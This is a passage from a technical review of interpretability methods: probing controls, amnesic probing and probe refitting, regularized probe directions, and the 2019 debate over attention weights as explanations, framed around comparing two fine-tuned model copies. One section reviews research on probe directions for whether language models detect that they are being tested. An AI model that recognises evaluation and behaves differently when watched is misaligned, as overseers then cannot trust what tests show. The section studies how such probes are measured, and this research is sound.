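Their main test used a six-layer model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced input tokens one at a time with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. In the last layer, these changes had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with raw attention weights and 0.71 with rollout. Rollout was only slightly better than raw weights on a small BERT variant fine-tuned for sentiment, which is closer to the team's case. That comparison used input gradients instead of token replacement, and the last-layer correlations were 0.09 for raw weights and 0.13 for rollout.

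Attention rollout assumes that information mixes linearly, in proportion to the attention weights. It leaves out value vectors and MLPs, and it treats all heads as equal. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) accordingly interprets rollout as a description of how attention spreads influence, not of how the activations evolve. As *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out, rollout also estimates how much each part of the input contributes regardless of which class the model favours, so a word that is evidence for answering a review can receive the same score as a word that is evidence against it.

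The fixed factor of 0.5 in attention rollout is a particular concern when comparing regularizers. With this factor, attention counts for half of each layer's output, regardless of how large the head outputs are relative to the residual stream. If stronger weight decay shrank the head outputs in B to a tenth of their size in A but left the attention weights unchanged, the two copies would have identical rollouts.

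## Controlled experiments on probes

The probe's five-point lead on B could come from the model, the probe, the reviews or the way the team fitted the probe. Since 2019, researchers have designed experiments to separate these sources, usually by changing one and holding the others fixed.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe with enough training data can learn a labelling by itself and use the activations only to tell which word it is looking at. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built a test for this. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they draw a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and give that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the context. "Cat" might become a preposition throughout. The random tags have about the same frequencies as the real ones but no linguistic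 content, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the gap between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Hewitt and Liang ran both tasks on the first contextual layer of ELMo.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
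| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, much smaller | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the same kind of probe scored higher on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably improve selectivity. Smaller hidden layers did, and so did weight decay at well-chosen strengths. Hewitt and Liang still see a use for hidden layers, because on the grammar task probes with them stayed more accurate than simpler probes even after tuning for selectivity.

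Selectivity can also rank two representations in the opposite order from accuracy. A linear probe predicts parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity is lower on the first (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that probes there rely on it. Similarly, if B's regularizer made individual words easier to recognise at layer 12, a probe could become more accurate on B than on A by learning that "refund" and "broken" tend to occur in negative reviews.

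The method assumes that only the probe can learn random labels, and *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges this. It prompts the language model to produce the property instead of training a separate classifier. On random part-of-speech tags, this approach reached 74.5%, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective of the methods compared, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper concludes that success on random labels may not come from the probe alone, because the activations may help too. The linear probe's 71.2% on ELMo is consistent with this, since a linear probe can memorise tags only if the activations make words easy to tell apart.

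Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of words, and that it is less clear how to build them for properties of whole sentences. Sentiment in the team's reviews is such a property. Giving each review its own random label would be useless, because no probe could predict the labels of reviews outside the training set. The control needs to assign random labels to something that recurs across reviews, such as the product, so that all reviews of one kettle share a label.

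*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to probes that predict whether an internal state from a model's written-out reasoning will lead to success when researchers copy it into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Against the second control, selectivity averaged 0.284 for the probes on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for those on Qwen 2.5 7B. These are differences in AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, so they detect more than position.

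### Untrained networks and surface features

Researchers can also put a probe's score in context by comparing it with the score from an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's context-free word vectors through a recurrent network with random weights. A linear probe on the output identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. Training the contextual layers made almost no difference to accuracy, but selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and only 20.6 for the random network, which suggests that probes on the trained layer relied less on word identity.

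Another control is to test whether a classifier can do the probe's task without anything the model's layers have computed. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) applies this control to probes for benchmark contamination, which try to detect from a model's activations whether test questions were in its training data. Researchers usually train these probes to separate texts the model has seen from texts it has not. In WikiMIA, a popular dataset for this purpose, the two groups come from before and after a cutoff date, so they also differ in topic and vocabulary. Braun built a baseline classifier from averaged token embeddings, character sequences, simple counts such as length and punctuation, and the probabilities that an unrelated reference model gives to the text. It classified 86% of WikiMIA correctly. On the Pile, a large text collection whose training and validation texts come from the same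 distribution, it stayed near chance, at 49% to 52%.

Correcting a probe's accuracy by subtracting the baseline's can produce false alarms when the baseline has many features. In simulations without contamination, the false alarm rate was 3% when the baseline had 96 features and 99% when it had 1,200. With the same number of examples, a classifier with more features estimates its boundary less precisely, so the larger baseline scored lower and the probe seemed to have an advantage.

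Braun's replacement has three parts.

- It compares layers with each other, using weights that add to zero. Any fixed baseline then cancels out.
- It subtracts the same comparison for a placebo, made by dividing texts that the model has never seen into two groups that differ on the surface about as much as the real ones.
- It shuffles the labels many times and refits the probe each time, which shows how large the statistic gets by chance.

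In simulations, the false alarm rate stayed close to the intended 5%. Braun then applied the design to a model that other researchers had deliberately contaminated with a random subset of a test file. One of four comparisons looked significant, with a p-value of 0.0075. But the placebo correction depended on how the texts happened to be divided, and it varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the statistic did under shuffled labels. Including this uncertainty raised the p-value to 0.0745.

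A and B receive the same reviews, so surface features of the text cannot by themselves explain the difference in probe accuracy between them, though they can explain much of the accuracy of each probe. If a simple word-count classifier identified sentiment with 88% accuracy, it would outperform the probe on A without using a language model.

### Properties that a model encodes without needing them

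Controls on the probe and the text can establish that a property is in the activations, but the model may not use it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) created tasks in which a chosen property could not help. They trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs from a standard dataset in which both main verbs are in the past tense. This left about 70,000 pairs for training. Because tense is the same in every example, it cannot help with the decision. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same number of ordinary pairs.

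Probes then tried to recover the property from sentences of both kinds. These are the results for a recurrent network that averages its states over the sentence:

| Property | Probe accuracy after ordinary training (%) | Probe accuracy when the property was constant in training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject singular or plural | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object singular or plural | 76.1 | 75.5 |

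Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Memorised words cannot explain the results, because the words that reveal the property differed between the probe's training and test sets. Much of the information came from the models' initial pretrained word vectors. Starting from random vectors instead cut the probe's accuracy on tense from 82.5% to 61.4% in a model trained on the full dataset. Even with random vectors, probes did about as well when tense was of no use for the model's task as when it might have helped.

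In a second experiment, the model had to decide whether two strings of letters start with the same letter, *a* or *b*. The researchers inserted a *c*, which was irrelevant to the task, at a random later position in half of the strings. Probes could still detect whether a string contained a *c* well above chance. When the researchers shrank the model's internal state, the probes' accuracy fell while accuracy on the main task held steady. The smaller model had apparently retained less irrelevant information. Model A may score lower on sentiment for a similar reason, in which case it would be the simpler of the two models.

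Ravichander and colleagues tested recurrent networks and a model that adds up word vectors, not transformers. Holding a property constant also puts no pressure on a model to discard it. Both points matter for fine-tuning, where a transformer starts with everything it learned earlier and may be under little pressure to discard any of it.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, found a related mismatch during pretraining, where a concept can become easier to decode while the model's loss becomes less sensitive to it. They followed 12 concepts, such as part of speech and type of named entity, through 19 checkpoints of two Pythia language models. At each checkpoint they measured selectivity and how sensitive the loss was to small changes along the probe's directions, compared with a control task's directions. Selectivity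 usually kept rising. In the larger model, the loss's sensitivity to six of the seven concepts with discrete labels peaked early and then declined, though it stayed above the control.

### Removing a property from the activations

A direct test of use is to remove the property and watch what the model does. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, do this with a procedure called iterative nullspace projection:

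1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Remove from every activation the part that lies along the probe's directions. For a single direction $\hat{w}$ of length one, this means replacing $h$ with $h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$.
3. Train a new probe on the result and remove its directions too. Repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.
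4. Pass the cleaned activations to the rest of the model and measure how its output changes.

Any large deletion can damage a model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. They applied the method to the last layer of BERT, whose activations have 768 entries, and measured how often the model still predicted the right word at each position. The unmodified model was right 94% of the time. The task is easy because the input included the words to be predicted.

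| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Most common label (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
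| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe finds the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing this information from BERT does not make its word predictions worse. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowers word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 or 5 points for removing random directions. Across the six properties tested, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the drop in word-prediction accuracy was only about 0.09. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the results show that high probe accuracy does not guarantee that the model uses a property in later computation.

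The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because removing 738 of 768 directions leaves almost nothing of the activation, and removing random directions does nearly as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also tested whether the missing property accounts for the damage by giving the model the correct labels and retraining its output layer. This restored full accuracy for the 12 parts of speech but only 74% for grammatical relations, so the procedure had also removed other information.

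The finding about phrases applies to only one place in the network, since BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, and it also depends on the input. When the researchers hid the words to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random information lowered it to 57.3%. The difference is small, but it suggests that BERT makes some use of phrase endings when those words are hidden.

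### Refitting the probe after a deletion

Fully erasing a property can require deleting hundreds of directions. In many studies, researchers delete only the direction that the first probe found. They conclude that the model uses the property if the model's accuracy falls, and that it does not otherwise. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that neither conclusion follows, because the deletion usually leaves the property in place.

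Jiang's example needs only two numbers. Let an activation contain a binary property $y$ twice, $h = (y, y)$, and let the probe read the first entry. Deleting the probe's direction gives

$$h' = (0, y).$$

The old probe now fails, but a new one can read $y$ from the second entry without any loss. If the model's later layers read the first entry, the model breaks even though $y$ is still available. If they read the second, the model's behavior doesn't change, even though it may depend entirely on $y$.

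To check for this, a researcher trains a fresh probe on the altered activations. Jiang ran the check on small four-layer networks of several designs, including transformers and Mamba, an architecture that updates a running state instead of using attention. The networks tracked one of three things through a sequence: whether the number of ones so far is odd or even (parity), the combined effect of a series of permutations, or the current depth of nested brackets. After Jiang deleted one direction, a fresh probe's accuracy stayed within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 runs. For bracket depth, the deletion lowered a transformer's accuracy on the task by close to a third, yet the new probe still scored 100%.

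Erasing the whole subspace with the procedure of Elazar and colleagues led to the opposite conclusion on parity and permutations. Jiang measured the cost as a share of the accuracy above chance,

$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy after removal}}{\text{original accuracy} - \text{chance}}.$$

Deleting one direction had reduced performance by at most about 0.05. Erasing the subspace lowered it by 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while erasing random subspaces of the same size lowered it by less than 0.04. Two pretrained models that Jiang fine-tuned on parity showed the same pattern. The drop was 0.71 for Pythia-160M, a transformer, and 0.89 for Mamba-130M, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 for random subspaces. The networks had depended on the property even though deleting single directions had failed to reveal it.

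Across four fine-tuning runs, the pretrained results had a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia and 0.19 for Mamba, so copies trained by the same recipe can differ considerably in how much they lose. Someone who compares one run of A with one run of B could mistake this variation for an effect of the regularizer. The erasure was also incomplete. When Jiang stopped after 256 directions, probes had fallen to chance in only 4 of 16 cases, so complete erasure might have caused larger losses. The test is less informative on bracket depth, because removing 256 random directions already caused a loss of 0.42 in Pythia.

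Choosing the layer with the highest probe score can miss the layer where the model is most sensitive to the probe's direction. In the Pythia model fine-tuned on brackets, the probe scored highest at layer 11, with 98.8%, but deleting its direction hurt the model most at layer 7, causing a 30-point drop. This deletion measures only the model's sensitivity to that one direction.

### How the fitting procedure changes the direction

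Jiang's example depends on the probe having picked the first entry. A ridge probe would give both entries equal weight, because two weights of one half have a smaller sum of squares than a single weight of one. Deleting the ridge probe's direction would then remove both copies of $y$. So how a researcher fits a probe affects which direction it finds, and Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) derive this effect in *Pretty Linear Liars*.

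They consider probes that predict a number, such as a person's year of birth, by least squares with a penalty $\lambda$ on squared weights. The calculation becomes simple when the axes are the principal components of the activations, which are directions whose coordinates are uncorrelated across the dataset. The weight for each direction can then be found separately. Let $z_j$ be the coordinate of example $j$ along one direction and $f_j$ its target value, both with their averages subtracted. The probe minimises

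$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} (w z_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda w^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives $\sum_j z_j (w z_j - f_j) + \lambda w = 0$. Dividing by $n$ turns the sums into a variance and a covariance, so that $w\,\mathrm{var}(z) - \mathrm{cov}(z, f) + (\lambda / n)\,w = 0$. Solving for $w$ gives

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(z, f)}{\mathrm{var}(z) + \lambda / n}.$$

Without a penalty, the probe divides by the variance alone, so it can give a very large weight to a direction along which the activations barely vary. For example, suppose there are 100 examples and the target has variance 1. Along a direction that the network uses, the variance is 4 and the covariance with the target is 1, so the weight is 0.25. Along a second direction, unrelated to the target, the variance is only 0.0001. Sampling noise will typically produce a covariance of about 0.001 there, so the weight is about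 10.

The unrelated direction now accounts for more than 99.9% of the probe's squared weight. This barely affects the predictions, because that coordinate is always close to zero. But moving the activations along the probe's direction shifts them almost entirely in a direction the network doesn't use. With $\lambda = 10$, the two weights become 0.244 and 0.010, and the probe points in the useful direction.

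Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, using 8,000 prompts that name a person and continue "was born in 19". They took the activation for one person and replaced its component along the probe's direction with the value from someone born in another decade. If the model uses that direction for birth years, its answer should move towards the second person's decade. They compared two probes with a direction they trained directly to change the answer.

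| Direction | Error in reading the birth year | Error of the model's answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Unregularized probe | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Direction trained on interventions | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The unregularized probe predicts birth year most accurately on its training data, but its error after the swap is the same as with no swap. The ridge probe cuts that error roughly in half, close to the error of the direction trained for the swap.

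On held-out people, the unregularized probe's reading error rose to 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ridge, so an ordinary test set would have exposed the problem. In the paper's other experiment, on a small transformer trained on sequences from a known random process, a test set would not have revealed it, because the unregularized probe was about ten times more accurate than ridge on held-out data even though moving the activations along its direction had almost no effect on the output.

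Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the penalty by its effect in interventions. As they increased it, the reading error kept rising, while the error after the intervention fell and then rose. They chose the penalty this way for their own ridge results, and even the best direction left a substantial error. The derivation also covers only probes for numerical targets, and there is still no corresponding theory for logistic classifiers such as the team's sentiment probe.

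### How the prompt changes the direction

Researchers compute some of the most widely used directions in current work without training a classifier, by taking the difference between a model's average activations on prompts with a property and on prompts without it. Several groups have used this method to study whether models detect that someone is testing them, and whether larger models do so more. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examines how much the answer depends on the wording of the prompts.

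Noël wrote six ways of presenting a task as a test and six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs around identical task texts. Each pair gives a direction for each model. A direction's score is the distance of its AUROC from 0.5, at the layer where that distance is largest. Across four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Two earlier studies had reported opposite trends, and both results fall within this range.

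Four models are very few for a correlation, but the trend for a given wording was largely the same on separate halves of the test items, and correlations of both signs also appeared in two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2. Comparing the directions shows the problem more clearly. Across ten models, two directions from the same wording but different tasks were practically identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different wordings had a similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

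In the main Qwen2.5 experiment, differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in scores. The ranking of the models changed with the wording, so adding wordings would make a comparison more reliable, but adding test items would barely help. Noël estimates that a sound comparison needs about nine wordings, assuming that models differ as much as the published scores suggest. The exact percentages were different in the other two model families, but differences between models accounted for a small share of the variance in all three.

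Another weakness is in the test set, whose examples of testing are artificial multiple-choice questions, while its examples of ordinary use are real user requests. A classifier that only counts words separates the two with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël also randomly flipped which prompt in each pair counted as positive, which removes the direction's meaning. The resulting directions still reached 70% to 116% of the scores in one of the earlier studies.

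The team's probe learns from labelled reviews, so these figures do not apply to it directly. But if the team places each review inside an instruction, such as "Decide whether staff should reply to this", the results will also depend on the instruction's wording, and whether A or B scores higher could change from one instruction to another.

### What positive and negative results license

A positive result from a well-controlled probe supports the claim that probes of this kind can extract the property, or something correlated with it, from this layer on similar texts. Ravichander and colleagues point out that a probe cannot isolate which of several correlated properties the model has encoded. Belinkov's review cites mixed evidence on whether models use the properties that probes can extract. Lovering and colleagues found that models tended to rely on properties that were easier to extract,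 as measured by description length. Tamkin and colleagues found that the layers with the best probe scores differed from the layers that mattered most in fine-tuning. To claim that a model uses a property, a researcher needs an intervention that removes it, a fresh probe to confirm that it is gone, and a random deletion of the same size for comparison.

Negative results also have limits. Elazar and colleagues reason that a model cannot use information that a probe predicts no better than chance, but one of Jiang's runs is a counterexample for linear probes. Erasing 23 directions from a small Mamba network trained on parity reduced a newly trained linear probe's accuracy to 51%, where chance was 50%, yet the network solved the task as well as before. The property may have survived in a form that linear probes cannot read. A negative result may also reflect too little data. Braun's test detected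 simulated contamination reliably only when the contamination raised the probe's accuracy by one or two points between the first layer and the best one. Braun asks researchers to report the smallest effect their test could detect.

Ravichander and colleagues nevertheless consider negative results potentially more informative than positive ones. If a model performs just as well after researchers have suppressed a property, it does not need that property for the task. If performance falls, the suppression may have damaged something else. The argument for negative results holds only if the suppression worked, which remains uncertain in Jiang's Mamba run.

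The probe found sentiment in both copies, so A's 86% is not a negative result. To learn which copy depends on sentiment, the team would have to erase it from each and see whether the copy then selects different reviews for an answer. If A's selection changed and B's did not, A would be the copy that relies on sentiment, despite its lower probe score.

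## Controlled experiments on attention weights as explanations

The equations for an attention head allow very different weights to produce the same output, but they don't show how often this happens in trained models or whether the weights still indicate which words matter. In 2019, three groups of researchers tested this on text classifiers and disagreed about what the results meant. Their models were much simpler than copies A and B, so the experiments are easy to follow but their results are hard to generalise.

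### The case against attention maps

Most of these models had the same design. A recurrent network, usually an LSTM, reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector $h_t$ for each word that also reflects the words around it. A single attention layer gives each vector a weight $\alpha_t$, and a classifier receives the weighted average:

$$h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha).$$

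Here $\theta$ contains the classifier's weights and $\sigma$ turns its score into a probability. Each word has one attention weight, and the classifier's only input is the average. If attention maps can explain predictions at all, this should be a favourable case.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained such models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news articles, hospital discharge summaries and questions about news stories. They reasoned that attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance. Their test has four steps:

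1. Run the model on a text and record the attention weights.
2. Compute the gradient of the output with respect to each word, keeping the attention weights fixed.
3. Delete each word in turn and record how far the output moves. This is the leave-one-out measure.
4. Rank the words by each measure and compare the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

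A $\tau$ of 0.4 means that two rankings agree on the order of 70% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The table shows averages, with a range where the two classes differ. For the last column, Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a network that processes each word separately.

| Dataset | Attention and gradients, LSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM | Attention and gradients, separate words |
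|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, single sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Film reviews, full length (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Posts about hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Discharge summaries, diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN stories | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Attention weights agreed weakly with gradients and deletions when the model used an LSTM, and much more strongly when it did not. Jain and Wallace suspected that the LSTM mixes information between words, so the weight displayed over "refund" applies to a vector that also carries information from neighbouring words. They did not treat gradients or deletions as the true measure of a word's importance, and they acknowledged that a long tail of irrelevant words could add noise to $\tau$. But that noise should also have affected the agreement between gradients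 and deletions, which was considerably higher on nearly all datasets.

Their other experiments changed only the attention weights. In one, they shuffled a text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. For a negative film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", that change was 0.006. Many other texts also had a large weight on one word and a prediction that hardly changed.

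In the other, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha, \tilde{\alpha}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde{\alpha} \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(\alpha + \tilde{\alpha}),$$

where KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The divergence is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that share no words. The search often came close to this maximum. In the film review, the original map emphasised "waste" and the new one emphasised "was", while the model's probability that the review was positive stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction.

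Discharge summaries of patients with diabetes were an exception. A few words in them are enough to determine the diagnosis, and moving attention away from those words changed the prediction.

### Removing words in order of attention

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test. They asked only whether the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of how the LSTM had already transformed the words. Their models sorted questions by topic (Yahoo Answers) and predicted star ratings (IMDb, Amazon and Yelp), with five or ten classes. Some models had one attention layer over all words. Others had one over the words of each sentence and another over the sentences, and for these they tested the sentence-level layer.

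The researchers removed an item by setting its weight to zero and rescaling the rest to add to 1. For example, removing the first of three items with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 leaves weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Without rescaling, the average vector would shrink in a way that never occurred during the classifier's training.

Removing the item with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in the recurrent models with sentence-level attention, 84% to 90% of the texts kept the same predicted class after either removal. This is partly because several sentences in a text, such as a question about sport, may each reveal the topic.

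Serrano and Smith removed items one at a time until the model's decision changed. They compared four orders of removal: by attention weight, at random, by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and by the product of weight and gradient. A good order should need few removals to change the decision. Ordering by attention often did better than the random order but worse than the gradient order. In ten of the 16 models that mixed information between words, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order on more than half of the texts. In all 16, it needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

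In models with one recurrent network and one attention layer over all words, the decision often stayed the same until most of the items were removed. It changed sooner in models that mixed information only between nearby words, and sooner still in models without any mixing, where attention ranked items about as well as gradients did. This pattern fits Jain and Wallace's results for words encoded separately. Attention weights became less informative as the vectors they applied to contained more information from other words.

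### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights separately for each text, independently of the parameters that normally compute them. No one had shown that a single trained model could produce all of those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation", so finding a second explanation does not refute the first. They proposed four tests and ran them on LSTM classifiers from the earlier study.

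The simplest experiment is to fix all attention weights at the same value and retrain the model. On business and world news, the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.964 with learned weights and 0.960 with equal weights. On diabetes data, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706. If a model does as well with equal weights, it doesn't need its attention layer, and shuffling the weights reveals little about whether they explain its predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both news datasets for this reason.

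Next, they trained eight models from different random starting points and compared their maps. The maps were stable on the short film reviews but varied widely for patients without diabetes, even though nobody had tried to make them differ. So chance variation in training could account for a difference between A and B, as in Jiang's fine-tuning runs.

They then trained an adversary, a complete model whose task was to imitate the original's predictions with different attention. Its loss was

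$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b),$$

where $a$ is the adversary, $b$ is the original, and TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences between their output probabilities. A larger $\lambda$ rewards the adversary more for moving its attention away from the original's. On all four remaining datasets the researchers found adversaries with an average divergence above 0.4 that predicted about as well as the original. But producing different weights with one set of parameters was harder than Jain and Wallace's search had suggested, and on most datasets larger differences in attention cost more accuracy in the imitation.

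The last test measures whether a set of weights is useful to another model. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a small network that processes each word without context, and imposed fixed attention weights on it. The table gives the network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
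| Taken from the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The small network performed better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights carry information about which words matter for the label. The network performed much worse with the adversary's weights, except on the anemia data, where those weights were also closer to the original ones.

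These results support faithfulness less strongly than they first appear to. The IMDb adversary in the table scored 0.905 as a classifier, but the small network reached only 0.700 with the adversary's attention weights. The vectors the adversary used evidently contained enough information for its predictions, even though their own words were poor clues. Two models can therefore predict equally well when only one has a helpful attention map. The term with $\lambda$ acts like a regularizer on attention, so a training penalty can change a map greatly while barely changing the predictions.

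Much of the dispute was about the word "explanation". Wiegreffe and Pinter held that several plausible explanations can coexist, but agreed that adversarial attention weights are a concern for anyone who wants a single faithful explanation. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that several explanations might be valid, and that their alternative weights might be unlikely under the original model. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), neither side had definitive theoretical support, since both relied mainly on experiments.

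### Tasks where the right focus is known

All these tests lack a ground truth, because nobody knows which words an LSTM ought to use. In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022) built tasks with a known ground truth. Each input has nine segments. One foreground segment determines the label, and the other eight are background. A focus network gives each segment an attention weight, and a classifier receives the weighted average. The interpretability score is the share of inputs in which the foreground segment gets the highest weight.

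Some of the trained models reached 100% accuracy while focusing correctly only about 67% of the time. In one of them, the focus network favoured the foreground segments of two classes over the background, but ranked the third class's foreground segments below the background. On inputs of the third class, the average therefore consisted mostly of background. The classifier learned to label such averages as class three, so its answers were all correct. The same architecture allowed a better solution, but training did not favour it once accuracy was perfect.

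Pandey and colleagues also examined a network that writes captions for photographs. They compared its attention when it wrote a word such as "dog" with a box people had drawn around the dog. The cosine similarity was 0.43 for the 20 most attended of 196 image patches and 0.24 for 20 random patches. The map therefore contained information about the object's location, even though the network had never seen the boxes. This agreement makes the map plausible, but it doesn't show that the network would have written another word if its attention had been elsewhere.

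### What changes in a transformer

Jain and Wallace tried the transformer's scoring formula, the scaled dot product, in their single attention layer and got comparable results. The surrounding architecture is a larger difference. An LSTM mixes information between words before attention selects from the result, whereas in a transformer attention does the mixing, in every layer. Fixing all the weights at equal values would therefore disable the only part of a transformer that moves specific information between positions, a far more drastic change than in the 2019 LSTM experiments.

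A transformer also has no single attention weight for each word. A token can influence the answer through hundreds of heads, and the residual stream carries the token's vector forward even where no other position attends to it. Zeroing one weight may leave the answer unchanged because another head supplied the same information, or may change it because later layers react to an unfamiliar input. Serrano and Smith listed multi-head attention and lower layers among the cases they had not tested.

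Experiments on transformers since then have had mixed results, beginning with Abnar and Zuidema's tests of attention rollout. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* defends attention on tasks that require context. It reports that the part of an attention matrix that affects the output gives minimally necessary and sufficient conditions for predicting the model's answer. That claim applies to a corrected matrix, not the raw weights that most tools display.

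Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed attention weights directly by adding a constant $\delta$ to the score of every article, preposition and punctuation mark before the softmax, in all layers and heads of several language models. With $\delta = 2$, average attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%. Prediction quality did not change measurably in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B. In OPT-1.3B, gains and losses at different distances roughly cancelled, and LLaMA-3.2-3B showed early signs of harm.

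The tokens themselves did matter in some cases. Replacing prepositions in OPT-1.3B hurt its predictions more than replacing random content words at 16 of the 21 distances tested. Dangal and Shakya concluded that such tokens contribute through what the model computes at their positions rather than how much attention they receive. However, they ran only two random seeds on each LLaMA model and verified the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens. Shifting attention in the same direction in all heads could also hide opposite effects in individual heads.

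### How much attention goes to sinks

Much of the attention in a transformer goes to attention sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) measures this as sink mass, the average share of attention on the first position, and compares it with the share each token would get if attention were spread evenly. In a text of 160 tokens, that even share is 1/160, so a sink mass of 0.5 is 80 times as large.

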